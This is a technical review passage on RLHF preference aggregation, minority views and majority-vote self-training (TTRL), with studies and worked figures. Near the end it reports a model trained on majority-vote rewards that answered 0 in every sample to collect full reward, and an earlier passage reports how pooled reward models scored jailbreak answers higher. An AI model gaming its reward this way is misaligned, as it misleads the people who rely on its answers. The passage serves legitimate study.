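Chakraborty and colleagues tested the approach with two groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4. The table shows how often a reward model predicted each group's choices, and how often the trained language model's answers beat those of the original model by each group's standards.

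| Training | Prediction accuracy, majority | Prediction accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, groups 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Not reported | Not reported | 57.5% | 60.0% |

At a ten-to-one ratio of majority to minority, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than chance. Training the language model on it made the answers worse for the minority than they were before that training. MaxMin-RLHF served both groups better, but the win rates come from only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be chance. The researchers describe sorting annotators from evenly sized groups, so the 1:1 row is the fairest comparison.

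The method has a drawback when groups want opposite things. If one group gets a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, and the other gets the reverse, the best policy under this rule, ignoring the penalty, splits evenly between A and B. That holds whether the smaller group is 40% of annotators or 2%, and whether its members hold a considered view or share a misunderstanding.

### Do trained models lose minority views?

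Recent experiments mostly show that training narrows a model's answers, though not always towards the majority. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. Each training run favoured one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. They used ordinary training on the favoured answers, RLHF, and direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

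The favoured side came to dominate the models' answers, even on topics missing from the training data. The models also became worse at arguing for or choosing the other side when told to. Weakening the penalty made them even worse at this.

Some of the RLHF runs used mixed preferences, with the favoured side winning on 75% or 55% of the training questions. Dierking and colleagues report that the favoured side became more dominant across the training setups they tested. But the winning side changed from question to question, which is different from a population in which 45% of people dissent on every question.

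The damage was partly reversible. In most failures, the model could not identify which answer expressed the requested view. After a little extra training in identifying it, one model's success at identifying and following either view rose from near zero to over 90%, while its usual answers stayed largely the same. The two tasks had similar wording, which may explain some of the recovery.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six models to imitate people from 14 countries who had answered the World Values Survey. The trained models matched individual respondents better but lost most of the differences between countries. On the researchers' diversity scale, real people scored 37.9, the original models between 17.5 and 31.2, and every trained model below 11. The researchers used ordinary training on people's answers, so this loss of diversity does not require RLHF.

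Real people gave the most common answer about 50% of the time. Five of the six models trained on all the countries gave it more often, up to 57.7% of the time. But when asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, nearly all the trained models always answered "Do not trust very much", although 53.8% of people had answered "Trust somewhat". The models had learned to give an answer close to most people's, which earns partial credit on an ordered scale, even though it wasn't the majority's answer.

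Other measures show less narrowing. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the variety of arguments that models gave to support particular values before and after alignment training. After training, variety was about the same or slightly lower for most models, and slightly higher for one model on one dataset. A model can give varied arguments for each value and still choose the same side almost every time.

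### Reward models for more than one view

A *pluralistic* reward model represents several sets of preferences. Training a separate model for each annotator would require many comparisons from each person, so researchers share information across annotators. *PEBS* (2026) calibrates rewards for each annotator by partial pooling, which draws on everyone's data when an annotator has supplied little. It points out that ordinary pooling fits an average annotator who may not resemble any real one.

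*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) instead describes each annotator as a weighted mixture of a few shared reward functions. For example, with two functions, one rewarding brevity and the other detail, an answer might score 2 on the first and −1 on the second. An annotator with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give it 1.7, while one with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would give it −0.4. The resulting personal reward models can act as a jury.

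Another approach starts from an existing general reward model. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) builds a reward model for each country and finds that country's distinctive preferences in the comparisons where its people disagree with the general model. It also warns that very large disagreements could make a country's model too biased.

The starting model also matters, because the usual penalty pulls every group's answers towards that model's answers. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore uses separate starting models for majority and minority users when predicting how satisfied they are with a conversation.

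These methods preserve a minority view only if the final system uses it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that a method can model diverse preferences and still select one answer as the target.

### When one answer is wanted

On some questions, preserving the split between annotators would be a mistake. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a refusal when someone asks how to poison a neighbour, and 40% prefer the instructions because they are more informative. A model that matched this split would help with the poisoning 40% of the time. At β = 0.1 it would still help about 2% of the time, so a developer might want a stronger push towards refusal. The same reasoning applies to factual questions when the majority is right.

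Simple pooling can also weaken safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful answer higher on 3.7% of these prompts, but was no better than chance at picking out the more helpful answer to ordinary requests. A model trained on the pooled choices picked out the more helpful answer 68.2% of the time, but scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of the jailbreaks.

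The researchers then trained a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of that range. An answer that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range and therefore a low score. This cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only to 66.2%. The method needed no record of which goal each annotator had followed. However, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) notes that in one common version of such models, comparisons alone cannot determine both the average and the spread of the scores, and adds coarse quality ratings to solve this.

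Dierking and colleagues propose adding a target for contested questions to ordinary reward training, which still covers all prompts. Developers choose how often each side of a value should appear in the model's answers, and a second model identifies the prompts where that target applies. In two preliminary tests, the model moved towards the rewarded side on one value, while its answers on another moved closer to the chosen mix.

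## Rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer

RLHF needs annotators to compare answers. For questions with a single right answer, such as mathematics problems, a developer can replace the annotators with repeated samples from the model. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), introduced in *TTRL*, does this with the questions the model will be tested on, but without their answers. In each round, the model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. The training program then uses 32 of those samples to train the model, rewarding the ones that match the label. The updated model generates the samples for the next round. Only the final answer counts, so two samples can match even if their reasoning differs.

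### What TTRL achieved

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, had the largest average gain in the main experiments. The table shows the percentage of its answers that were right.

| Test | Before | After TTRL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a hard school competition | 12.9 | 40.2 |
| AMC, an easier competition | 35.6 | 68.1 |
| MATH-500, 500 competition problems | 46.7 | 83.4 |
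| GPQA, graduate-level science | 29.1 | 27.7 |

Across six models, the average score on the four tests rose by 8 to 24 percentage points. On MATH-500, accuracy rose almost as fast as when the researchers trained the same model on the correct answers. A model trained on one test also improved on the others, so it had not simply memorised a list of answers.

The researchers give two main reasons why this works when many labels are wrong. One is that the labels improve as the model does, because every round has a new vote. The other is that a wrong label can still produce the right reward, which they call a "lucky hit". A wrong answer that doesn't match the wrong label gets a reward of 0, as it would have with the right label. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most frequent answer made up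 only 16.6% of the samples, so most wrong answers didn't match the wrong label.

Reward accuracy can be misleading, however. Suppose that 16 samples contain one wrong answer three times, the right answer once and twelve other wrong answers once each. The label is wrong, yet 12 of the 16 rewards are correct. Because the other four are incorrect, training makes the repeated wrong answer more likely and treats the right answer like the twelve other wrong ones.

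The gains were smaller on harder questions. When the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. Its answers to the easiest questions also shrank from an average of 2,339 tokens (pieces of words) to 624. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so some of the improvement may have come from the model finishing more of them within the limit.

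### One update in numbers

How much training raises or lowers a sample's probability depends on how the vote splits. TTRL usually uses an algorithm called GRPO, which scores each sample by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward of all samples for the same question, and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. Training then makes samples with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

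Suppose 9 of 16 samples give the same wrong answer and 7 give the right one. The wrong answers get a reward of 1 and the right ones get 0. The average reward is 9/16 = 0.5625 and the standard deviation is √(0.5625 × 0.4375) = 0.496. Each wrong answer scores (1 − 0.5625)/0.496 = +0.88, and each right answer scores (0 − 0.5625)/0.496 = −1.13.

| Wrong to right | Score of each wrong answer | Score of each right answer |
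|---|---|---|
| 9 to 7 | +0.88 | −1.13 |
| 12 to 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 to 1 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 to 0 | 0 | No right answers left |

Training penalizes a sample for disagreeing with the majority most strongly when it is the only one that disagrees. Once all 16 samples agree, every reward equals the average and the question no longer affects training, so if the majority is wrong, nothing brings the right answer back. When the majority is right, the same calculation helps by removing the last mistakes.

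If a vote is close, a later vote can still reverse it. If the model gives the right answer with probability 7/16, that answer wins a new vote of 64 samples about 13% of the time, and the next update then makes it more likely. At a probability of 1/16, it has practically no chance of winning.

### Why a single question converges

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, prove that training on one question with this reward drives the probability of the model's most probable answer to 1. If *p* is that probability and the *q*'s are the probabilities of the other answers, an equation from their proof gives the speed of the change as

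$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p^2\Big[(1-p)^2+\sum_j q_j^2\Big].$$

The right-hand side is positive until *p* reaches 1, so the leading answer always gains. The formula does not depend on whether that answer is correct. With only two answers, the speed is 2*p*²(1 − *p*)², which is highest when the vote is evenly split.

The proof treats the probability of each answer as a separate number that training can adjust freely. It also assumes very small updates and a negligible penalty for moving away from the starting model. A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update on one question changes its answers to others. The effects of wrong labels on different questions may therefore partly cancel out.

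He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, reach a similar result with a penalty of strength β. If a round of training ran to completion, the majority answer's probability would rise from *p* to

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

At β = 1, a wrong answer with 9/16 (56%) of the probability would rise to 78% after one round, 90% after two and 96% after three. In the RLHF calculation, the penalty tied the model to a fixed starting point, which limited the majority's final share. Here each round starts from the previous round's model, so the share keeps growing. Actual updates make only part of this change in each round, but He and colleagues prove that the process still converges if each update makes enough progress.

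They call this *sharpening*, because training concentrates probability on an answer that the model already favoured. Their proof assumes that the most frequent answer never changes. To check this assumption, they trained a model separately on each of four questions, with 1,024 samples per vote. The most frequent answer stayed the same in each case, and its share rose to at least 98.5% within 50 updates. One of these answers started with only 6.6% of the samples, so an answer can take over without starting with more than half of them, as long as it starts ahead of every other answer.

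### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, the majority-vote reward worked at least as well as rewards based on the correct answers. With further training, the model's answers to the same problem agreed more often, but its accuracy on three competitions fell. They varied four training settings across five rewards based on the model's own outputs, and nearly every combination eventually failed. Even the most stable combinations lasted only about 1,000 updates.

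Zhang and colleagues' results fit the early part of this pattern. They made one pass through their training data, and a 3-billion-parameter model scored 67.8% on MATH-500 with TTRL and 67.4% with GRPO using correct answers. A convergence theorem describes where training ends, and a developer who stops early may get most of the benefit before the errors outweigh it.

Whether the model collapsed also depended on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, with 600 updates each. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. With 32 problems, it quickly became almost unanimous on each one, but its overall behaviour changed only about half as much as with 512. They suggest that the model learns isolated answers from a small set without changing how it reasons in general. Training on 32 problems whose initial majority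 answers were nearly all wrong even improved accuracy on a different test, though the model may still be confidently wrong about those 32 problems.

To see what happens within a question, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time. They rewarded answers to which the model gave a high probability, instead of using a majority vote. In 22 cases, the model only became more certain of its initial answer, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

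How long a model lasts before collapsing may help predict how much it will gain from ordinary training with correct answers. Seven models took between 34 and 383 updates to collapse, meaning that fewer than 1% of their rewards were correct, and those that lasted longer generally gained more. A developer could therefore compare models this way before paying for a full training run, although seven models are a small sample.

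### Tracking questions one by one

A model's average score can rise while it gets worse at some questions. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this by following each question through TTRL training of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. They pooled the results from MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME.

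For each question, the share of samples that were right was measured at the start (the average of the first three checkpoints) and at the end (the average of the last five). A question was *degraded* if the share was at least 50% at the start and then fell by more than 20 percentage points. It was *learned* if the share rose from below 15% to at least 50%. It was *right throughout* if the share was at least 70% at the start and at least 60% at the end.

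By these definitions, 44.5% of questions were right throughout, 0.7% were learned and 21.6% degraded. Average accuracy still rose. Lin and colleagues conclude that TTRL mostly sharpens answers the model could already give, and that it degrades about 31 questions for every one the model learns.

The models differed greatly, as the MATH-500 results show:

| Model | Right throughout | Learned | Degraded | Average accuracy before and after |
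|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 0.2% | 53.8% | 43.9% to 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0% | 0.6% | 13.8% | 77.2% to 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 52.9% to 89.1% |

Llama's results on MATH-500 account for nearly four fifths of the degraded cases in the pooled figure. The damage was worst when a model could solve many of the questions but not reliably. Llama had almost no right answers to lose on the 2025 AIME. At the first checkpoints, Qwen3-4B already answered three quarters of the MATH-500 questions correctly most of the time, so majority voting usually reinforced correct answers.

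The ratio of 31 to 1 exaggerates the imbalance, because the definition of "learned" is much stricter than that of "degraded". A question that improves from 20% to 90% counts as "marginal stable", which Lin and colleagues describe as showing no significant change. Gains made before or during the first three checkpoints can also count as existing ability. Qwen3-4B's average rose by 36 points although it "learned" only 0.4% of the questions. Even if most of that gain is sharpening, it helps anyone who asks the model a question only once.

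Llama's figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. Accuracy on its degraded questions fell by an average of 63 percentage points, so it could have averaged no more than 37% at the end. Even if every other question had the highest accuracy the definitions allow, the overall average could not exceed about 45%, but Lin and colleagues report 52.1%. The two measurements must differ in some way. The theory makes the direction of the finding plausible, but the exact share of degraded questions is uncertain.

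### The flip rate as a warning sign

Without gold labels, a project can still measure how often the model's majority answer changes, though not which questions the model has become worse at answering. Lin and colleagues define the *flip rate* as the share of questions whose majority answer differs from the one in the previous training step. For a single question, it is the share of recent steps in which the majority answer changed. For example, if the answer changed in two of the last five steps, the flip rate is 0.4.

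In the experiments, the flip rate typically rose early in training, while right and wrong answers were still competing, then fell as one answer took over. Differences in accuracy between the models appeared only after that. On MATH-500, Llama's samples contained the right answer 41.1% of the time while the flip rate was high and only 3.3% after it had collapsed. Among the questions that Llama ended up getting wrong or answering much less accurately, the right answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none in the last third of training.

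Lin and colleagues call the early period the *correct-answer extinction window*. It lasted roughly the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on the AIME questions. When the model got worse on a question, it rarely recovered, as the update arithmetic would suggest.

These changes in the vote also show a limit of He and colleagues' convergence proof, which assumes a stable majority and so applies only once one answer has a secure lead. When two answers are close, chance can decide which one takes over.

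A falling flip rate shows only that the label is settling, and it can fall whether the model is settling on a right or a wrong answer. A developer can use it to decide when to check a question, but still has to check the answer.

### TTRL-Guard

Lin and colleagues use the flip rate in a modified training method, TTRL-Guard, which has three rules:

- **Weaker updates for unstable labels.** With a flip rate of 0.4, a question's update keeps 80% of its usual strength. If the leading answer also has more than 60% of the samples, the strength falls to 56%. The method also slightly weakens updates on questions where one answer has always dominated.
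- **A small reward for large minorities.** While a question's flip rate is above 0.3, an answer other than the majority's gets a small reward if at least 8 of 32 samples give it.
- **Skipped updates after a contest.** If the majority answer used to change often but now holds more than half the samples on average, the program skips the question's update with a probability of 70%. It skips at most a quarter of the questions in any step.

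The weakening has to apply to the whole update, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation and would cancel a weakening applied only to them. The minority reward can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing, but it also rewards wrong answers that are common enough. The last rule has a similar weakness, since a question may have been contested and then settled correctly.

On MATH-500, Llama got worse on 60.2% of questions under TTRL and 28.0% under TTRL-Guard, including questions with smaller losses from a lower starting point. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 15.8% and 5.4%. Neither model newly learned more than 1% of the questions, so TTRL-Guard mainly protected what they could already do.

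Lin and colleagues also compared TTRL-Guard with SCOPE, which uses the model's confidence in each step of its reasoning, and CoVerRL, which trains the model to check answers as well as produce them. The table shows average accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500.

| Model | Before training | TTRL | CoVerRL | SCOPE | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.3 | 24.1 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
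| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.3 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 42.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 59.7 |

TTRL-Guard beat plain TTRL for all three models, but SCOPE had the highest average for Llama. SCOPE's lead was clearest on MATH-500, where it scored 61.7% and TTRL-Guard scored 57.3%. CoVerRL beat TTRL-Guard on AMC with Qwen2.5-7B (55.0% to 53.8%) and on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-4B (40.5% to 37.8%). TTRL-Guard's largest gain over TTRL was for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2025, from 15.6% to 24.1%. That is a relative improvement of 54%, but only two or three more right answers on a 30-question test.

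Shorter training might work as well as TTRL-Guard on some tests. In the original *TTRL* experiments, Llama-3.2-3B also started at 43.9% on MATH-500 but reached 61.6% with the unmodified method, higher than with TTRL-Guard. Those experiments used 10 passes through the questions, while Lin and colleagues used 30. The longer training may have continued past the point where the model performed best, as in He and colleagues' experiments, although Lin and colleagues also sampled a different number of answers for testing than the original experiments did.

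According to Lin and colleagues, TTRL-Guard works best when a model initially answers between 30% and 70% of questions correctly. Below that range, there may be too few right answers to protect, and above it few questions are at risk. They warn that settings chosen for one dataset may reduce accuracy on another. They compared settings by their effect on accuracy, and measuring accuracy requires some gold labels.

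## When wrong majority labels cancel out and when they do not

The proofs in the previous section cover one question at a time. Real training adds up the changes from a whole batch of questions and applies the total to parameters that all the questions share. The strongest argument against expecting majority-vote rewards to entrench errors comes from Wilson and colleagues, who argue that wrong labels misdirect training only if many of them push the model the same way, and that in mathematics they mostly don't.

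It also explains some results that are puzzling when each question is considered separately. In the original *TTRL* experiments, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training only strengthened each question's initial majority answer, that figure could not have risen.

### One question's share of an update

A *gradient* is a list of numbers, one for each model parameter, giving the direction and size of the change that would raise the reward. Each question has its own gradient, and the update is the sum of these gradients.

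Wilson and colleagues measured how much a question's own gradient changes the model's output on that question. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a different question's gradient still had between 53% and 59% of the effect. In a large batch, the other questions therefore account for most of the change. With 64 or 128 questions per batch, a question's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.83% of the change in its output, depending on the model. With 8 questions, it accounted for 3% to 30%.

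These percentages understate a question's influence on itself because the measure grows with the square of the step (a step ten times as long changed it about a hundred times as much). On a scale proportional to the step, the shares in the large batches would be about 3% to 9%, which is still small. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base contained 76 questions with a wrong majority answer and at least one right sample. The researchers estimate that the majority-vote update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

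### Shrinkage and misdirection

The *gold update* is the update that the same samples would produce if the correct answers determined the rewards. For 100 questions, it is like taking 100 steps north, one per question. If 30 labels are wrong and each turns its step east or west at random, the model moves 70 steps north and typically about √30, or 5.5, steps to one side, which puts it 4° off course. If all 30 wrong labels turn their steps east, the model is 23° off course. With 10,000 questions and the same share of wrong labels, random errors put the model only half a degree off course, but shared errors still put it 23° off.

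Wilson and colleagues call the lost distance north *shrinkage* and the sideways movement *misdirection*:

$$G_{\text{majority}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp.$$

Here β is the shrinkage, 0.3 in the example, and *E*⊥ is the part of the update at right angles to the gold update. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, so it mainly slows training. Misdirection changes what the model learns. Their Proposition 2 gives its size *R*, relative to the gold update:

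$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

*B* is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share with wrong labels. *s*ₑ is the typical size of a wrong label's sideways push, and *s*_g is the typical size of a question's gold gradient. One ρ term measures how well pairs of these pushes line up on average, and the other measures the same for pairs of gold gradients. Both run from 0 (no common direction) to 1 (the same direction).

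If ρₑ is 0, the numerator of the second fraction stays at 1 while the denominator grows with the batch size, so misdirection shrinks toward 0 however many labels are wrong. If ρₑ is above 0, the numerator grows too, so *R* levels off at ε(*s*ₑ/*s*_g)√(ρₑ/ρ_g) and no batch size can bring it lower.

Real gold gradients line up much less well than 100 steps north. For Qwen3-4B-Base, ρ_g was about 0.02. The table uses this value, with 30% of labels wrong and pushes of equal size:

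| Questions in the batch | Misdirection if errors share no direction | Misdirection if errors line up as well as gold gradients do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Errors correlated across questions limit training on majority labels in a similar way to how errors correlated across judges limit a panel. All 64 samples can make the same mistake on one question without misdirecting the update much, provided that the mistakes on other questions push the update in different directions.

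### Measurements on five models

To compare rewards fairly, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every sampled answer and calculated the update each reward would have produced from the same samples. They compared these updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

Even two gold updates from different questions have a cosine well below 1, because much of each gradient is specific to its question. The researchers therefore split the questions into halves and calculated

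$$c = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}},$$

where *X* is the cosine between the majority-vote update on one half and the gold update on the other, *Y* is the cosine between the two gold updates, and *Z* is the cosine between the two majority-vote updates. For Llama-3.2-3B, this is 0.360/√(0.371 × 0.352), or about 1. The two rewards gave the same direction on average, although each update was noisy.

All five models had values between 0.99 and 1.02, and every 95% interval included 1. Some intervals were wide, with the one for Qwen3-1.7B-Base allowing a difference of about 9° and the one for Llama-3.2-3B about 23°. Qwen3-4B-Base provides more direct evidence that the errors cancel, because its errors on different questions were no more aligned than the gradients from a purely random reward.

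These comparisons leave out questions on which all 16 samples were right or all were wrong, because such questions have no gold gradient. This rule excluded 92 of the 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base. If every sample is wrong, a majority-vote reward can only strengthen a wrong answer. Adding the excluded questions left *c* at 0.985, still within error of 1, but raised the misdirection in that batch from 0.43 to 0.75.

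### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

Wilson and colleagues also corrupted gold rewards deliberately. If each reward has a 20% chance of being flipped between 0 and 1, a right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.6 but still favours right answers. For comparison, they flipped the same share of rewards by a rule, taking the reward from the longest right answers and giving it to the shortest wrong ones. The table shows *c* for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

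| Rewards flipped | At random | By answer length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values of *c* above 1 come from estimation error. A value of 0.29 means the update was 73° from the gold direction, and at 30% it pointed slightly against that direction. The majority-vote reward was wrong for 7.5% of the same samples and had a *c* of 0.997. Some shared preferences do less harm. An existing reward model favoured similar kinds of answer on every question and had a *c* of 0.98.

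The random-flip test is milder than training on a wrong majority label. It flips the rewards of individual samples, so right answers to a question still tend to receive higher rewards than wrong ones, whereas a wrong label rewards the same wrong answer every time it appears. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested wrong labels of this kind by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three passes on mathematics problems, with model-generated wrong answers as the answer key for some or all of them. Accuracy was 1.5% lower than with correct keys when 10% of the keys were wrong, and 9.8% lower when all of them were. An earlier study had reported less damage, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of its "wrong" answers were right.

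Their wrong keys also stayed fixed, while majority labels change with the model. After 20 training steps, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the model's samples with its majority answers from before training. These old labels were right almost as often as current ones (33% against 35%), but the update they produced kept only 63% of the gold update's strength, compared with 98% for current labels. Freezing the labels would break the feedback loop but lose much of the useful signal.

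### What happened during training

Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with gold rewards and once with majority-vote rewards. Each step used 256 questions with 16 samples each. They tested the model on MATH-500, taking 64 samples per problem.

Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer had become correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as we would expect from resampling alone. Only 3 of the other 68 went from right to wrong. Since almost none of these problems were in the training data, the corrections must have come from training on other questions.

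Gold rewards still worked better. They raised the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 by 26.2 percentage points, against 23.7 for majority-vote rewards. The accuracy of majority answers rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with gold rewards and to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards. Majority-vote rewards therefore achieved about 90% of the gold rewards' gain in single-answer accuracy, but only about a quarter of their gain in majority-answer accuracy. The model trained with majority-vote rewards mostly learned to give its majority answer more often, as the sharpening theory predicts.

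Wrong majority answers also gained weight during training with majority-vote rewards, a sign of entrenchment, even though their effects on the overall direction largely cancelled. At the start, the share of training samples that matched the majority was 9 percentage points higher than the share that were right. This gap grew to 15 points with majority-vote rewards but stayed at 9 or 10 with gold rewards.

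The errors also did not cancel perfectly from step to step. Between steps 3 and 11, their running total grew in proportion to the number of steps raised to the power 0.594, compared with 0.540 for errors with randomly chosen signs (*p* = 0.005). At those rates, ten times as many steps would multiply the total by 3.9 instead of 3.5. The difference is small and comes from only nine steps of one run.

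### Why other training runs did more damage

The degraded questions that Lin and colleagues counted and the collapses that He and colleagues saw came from the same kind of reward. The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Model | Training questions | Times each came up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | About 5,000 | Probably once | Hard test problems gained 13 right majorities and lost 3 |
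| Lin and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 500 | 30 | 53.8% of questions degraded |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 500 | 30 | 0.8% of questions degraded |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32 | 600 | No collapse |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 16,384 | About once | Collapse |

The findings of Wilson et al. and Lin et al. conflict less when the models are similar. Both teams saw little damage in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Llama-3.2-3B accounted for most of the questions on which Lin et al. saw degradation, but Wilson et al. measured that model only before training.

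Repetition probably explains some of the rest. If a question comes up 30 times and its majority answer stays wrong, its label pushes the model the same way each time, and the pushes add up to 30 times the first. Thirty unrelated errors of the same size would typically add up to only √30, or about 5.5, times one of them. Small test sets also limit how many different questions a batch can contain. The 2025 AIME has 30 questions, so no batch drawn from it can contain 64 different ones. Wilson and colleagues expect repeated questions to cause trouble, but they did not test this, and applying it to Lin and colleagues' results is an inference.

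However, fresh questions alone do not prevent damage, since He and colleagues' model collapsed on the largest training set but not on the smallest. A likely explanation is that repeating a few questions mostly affects the answers to those questions, while a long run on many questions gives a small shared error time to build up and affect every answer. Wilson and colleagues' run was too short to show this build-up, and they did not analyse what happened after step 20, by which time the model's outputs had already begun to grow more random.

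The studies also measured different things. An update can point in the right direction on average while the model gets worse at particular questions. *TRUER* (2026) examined the rewards while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on MATH-500. The rewards did not consistently become more accurate with more training, and late in the run 82% of the reward errors were rewards for wrong answers. Wang and colleagues, who proved that extra samples cannot correct a wrong majority, also derived an upper limit on the error of a model trained on majority labels. That limit includes the share of questions with a wrong majority, a term that adding more questions does not remove. This is compatible with cancellation, because an upper limit must cover the case where all the errors push the model in the same direction.

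### How a small shared error can take over

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mathematical explanation for collapse on large training sets. Suppose every question has the answer "yes" or "no". The model leans towards "yes" on half of them and "no" on the other half, giving its preferred answer 60% of the time. With three samples per vote, the average push towards a question's preferred answer is

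$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

where *p* is that answer's probability. The push is 0.048 on every question, so the pushes towards "yes" and "no" cancel.

Now suppose that chance nudges the whole model slightly towards "yes". The first half of the questions moves to 62% "yes" and the second half to 58% "no". The pushes become 0.057 towards "yes" and 0.039 towards "no", so they no longer cancel, and the difference makes the nudge bigger. If the model had started at 90%, a similar nudge would have produced pushes of 0.062 towards "yes" and 0.080 towards "no", which would have reversed it. The effect changes from enlarging the nudge to reversing it at a starting point of about 79%.

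Training therefore becomes a race. Each question's own parameters learn only from that question, so with more questions, the model takes longer to become confident about each one. Meanwhile, parameters that affect every answer learn from all the questions, and the shared nudge keeps growing. The number of questions above which the nudge wins is roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln(F_{\max}/F_{\text{start}})},$$

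where δ is the size of the first nudge, λ is the strength of the shared parameters' effect on each answer, *F*_start is the initial push and *F*_max is its highest possible value, 0.096.

In one set of simulations, the threshold was about 536 questions. Above it, the model eventually gave the same answer to every question, and its accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while its majority-vote reward approached 1. Raising the batch size from 8 to 128 moved the threshold only from 355 questions to 765. A larger batch makes the initial shift smaller, consistent with Wilson and colleagues' formula, but feedback can still amplify it.

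Ding also trained a small neural network to compare sums of digits. The network never collapsed when its design prevented a shared push towards one answer, and it did collapse when Ding added such a push back. But it collapsed more often than the theory predicted, and Ding did not test a pretrained language model. It is therefore unproven whether this mechanism caused the collapses that He and colleagues saw.

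Majority-vote training can lead a language model to give the same wrong answer in every sample. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of this training on science questions. In one, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All the samples gave 0, so they earned the full reward.

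### Opinions and common misconceptions

Mathematical mistakes may cancel out because they are so varied. If a model drops a minus sign in one problem and miscounts the cases in another, the effects of the two errors on training have little in common. A misconception, however, affects many questions in the same way. If a model treats the slang phrase from the earlier example as harmless, its wrong labels on all 30 comments containing the phrase reinforce the same mistake, and a larger batch drawn from the same comments would not help. Wilson and colleagues expect majority-vote rewards to do worst relative to gold rewards on errors like these.

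Cancellation is not as reassuring for opinions, because they have no right answer and so no gold update to compare with. If a model leans towards one political side on most questions, rewarding its majority answers would probably strengthen that lean on all of them. This is an inference from the theory, and Wilson and colleagues trained only on mathematics.

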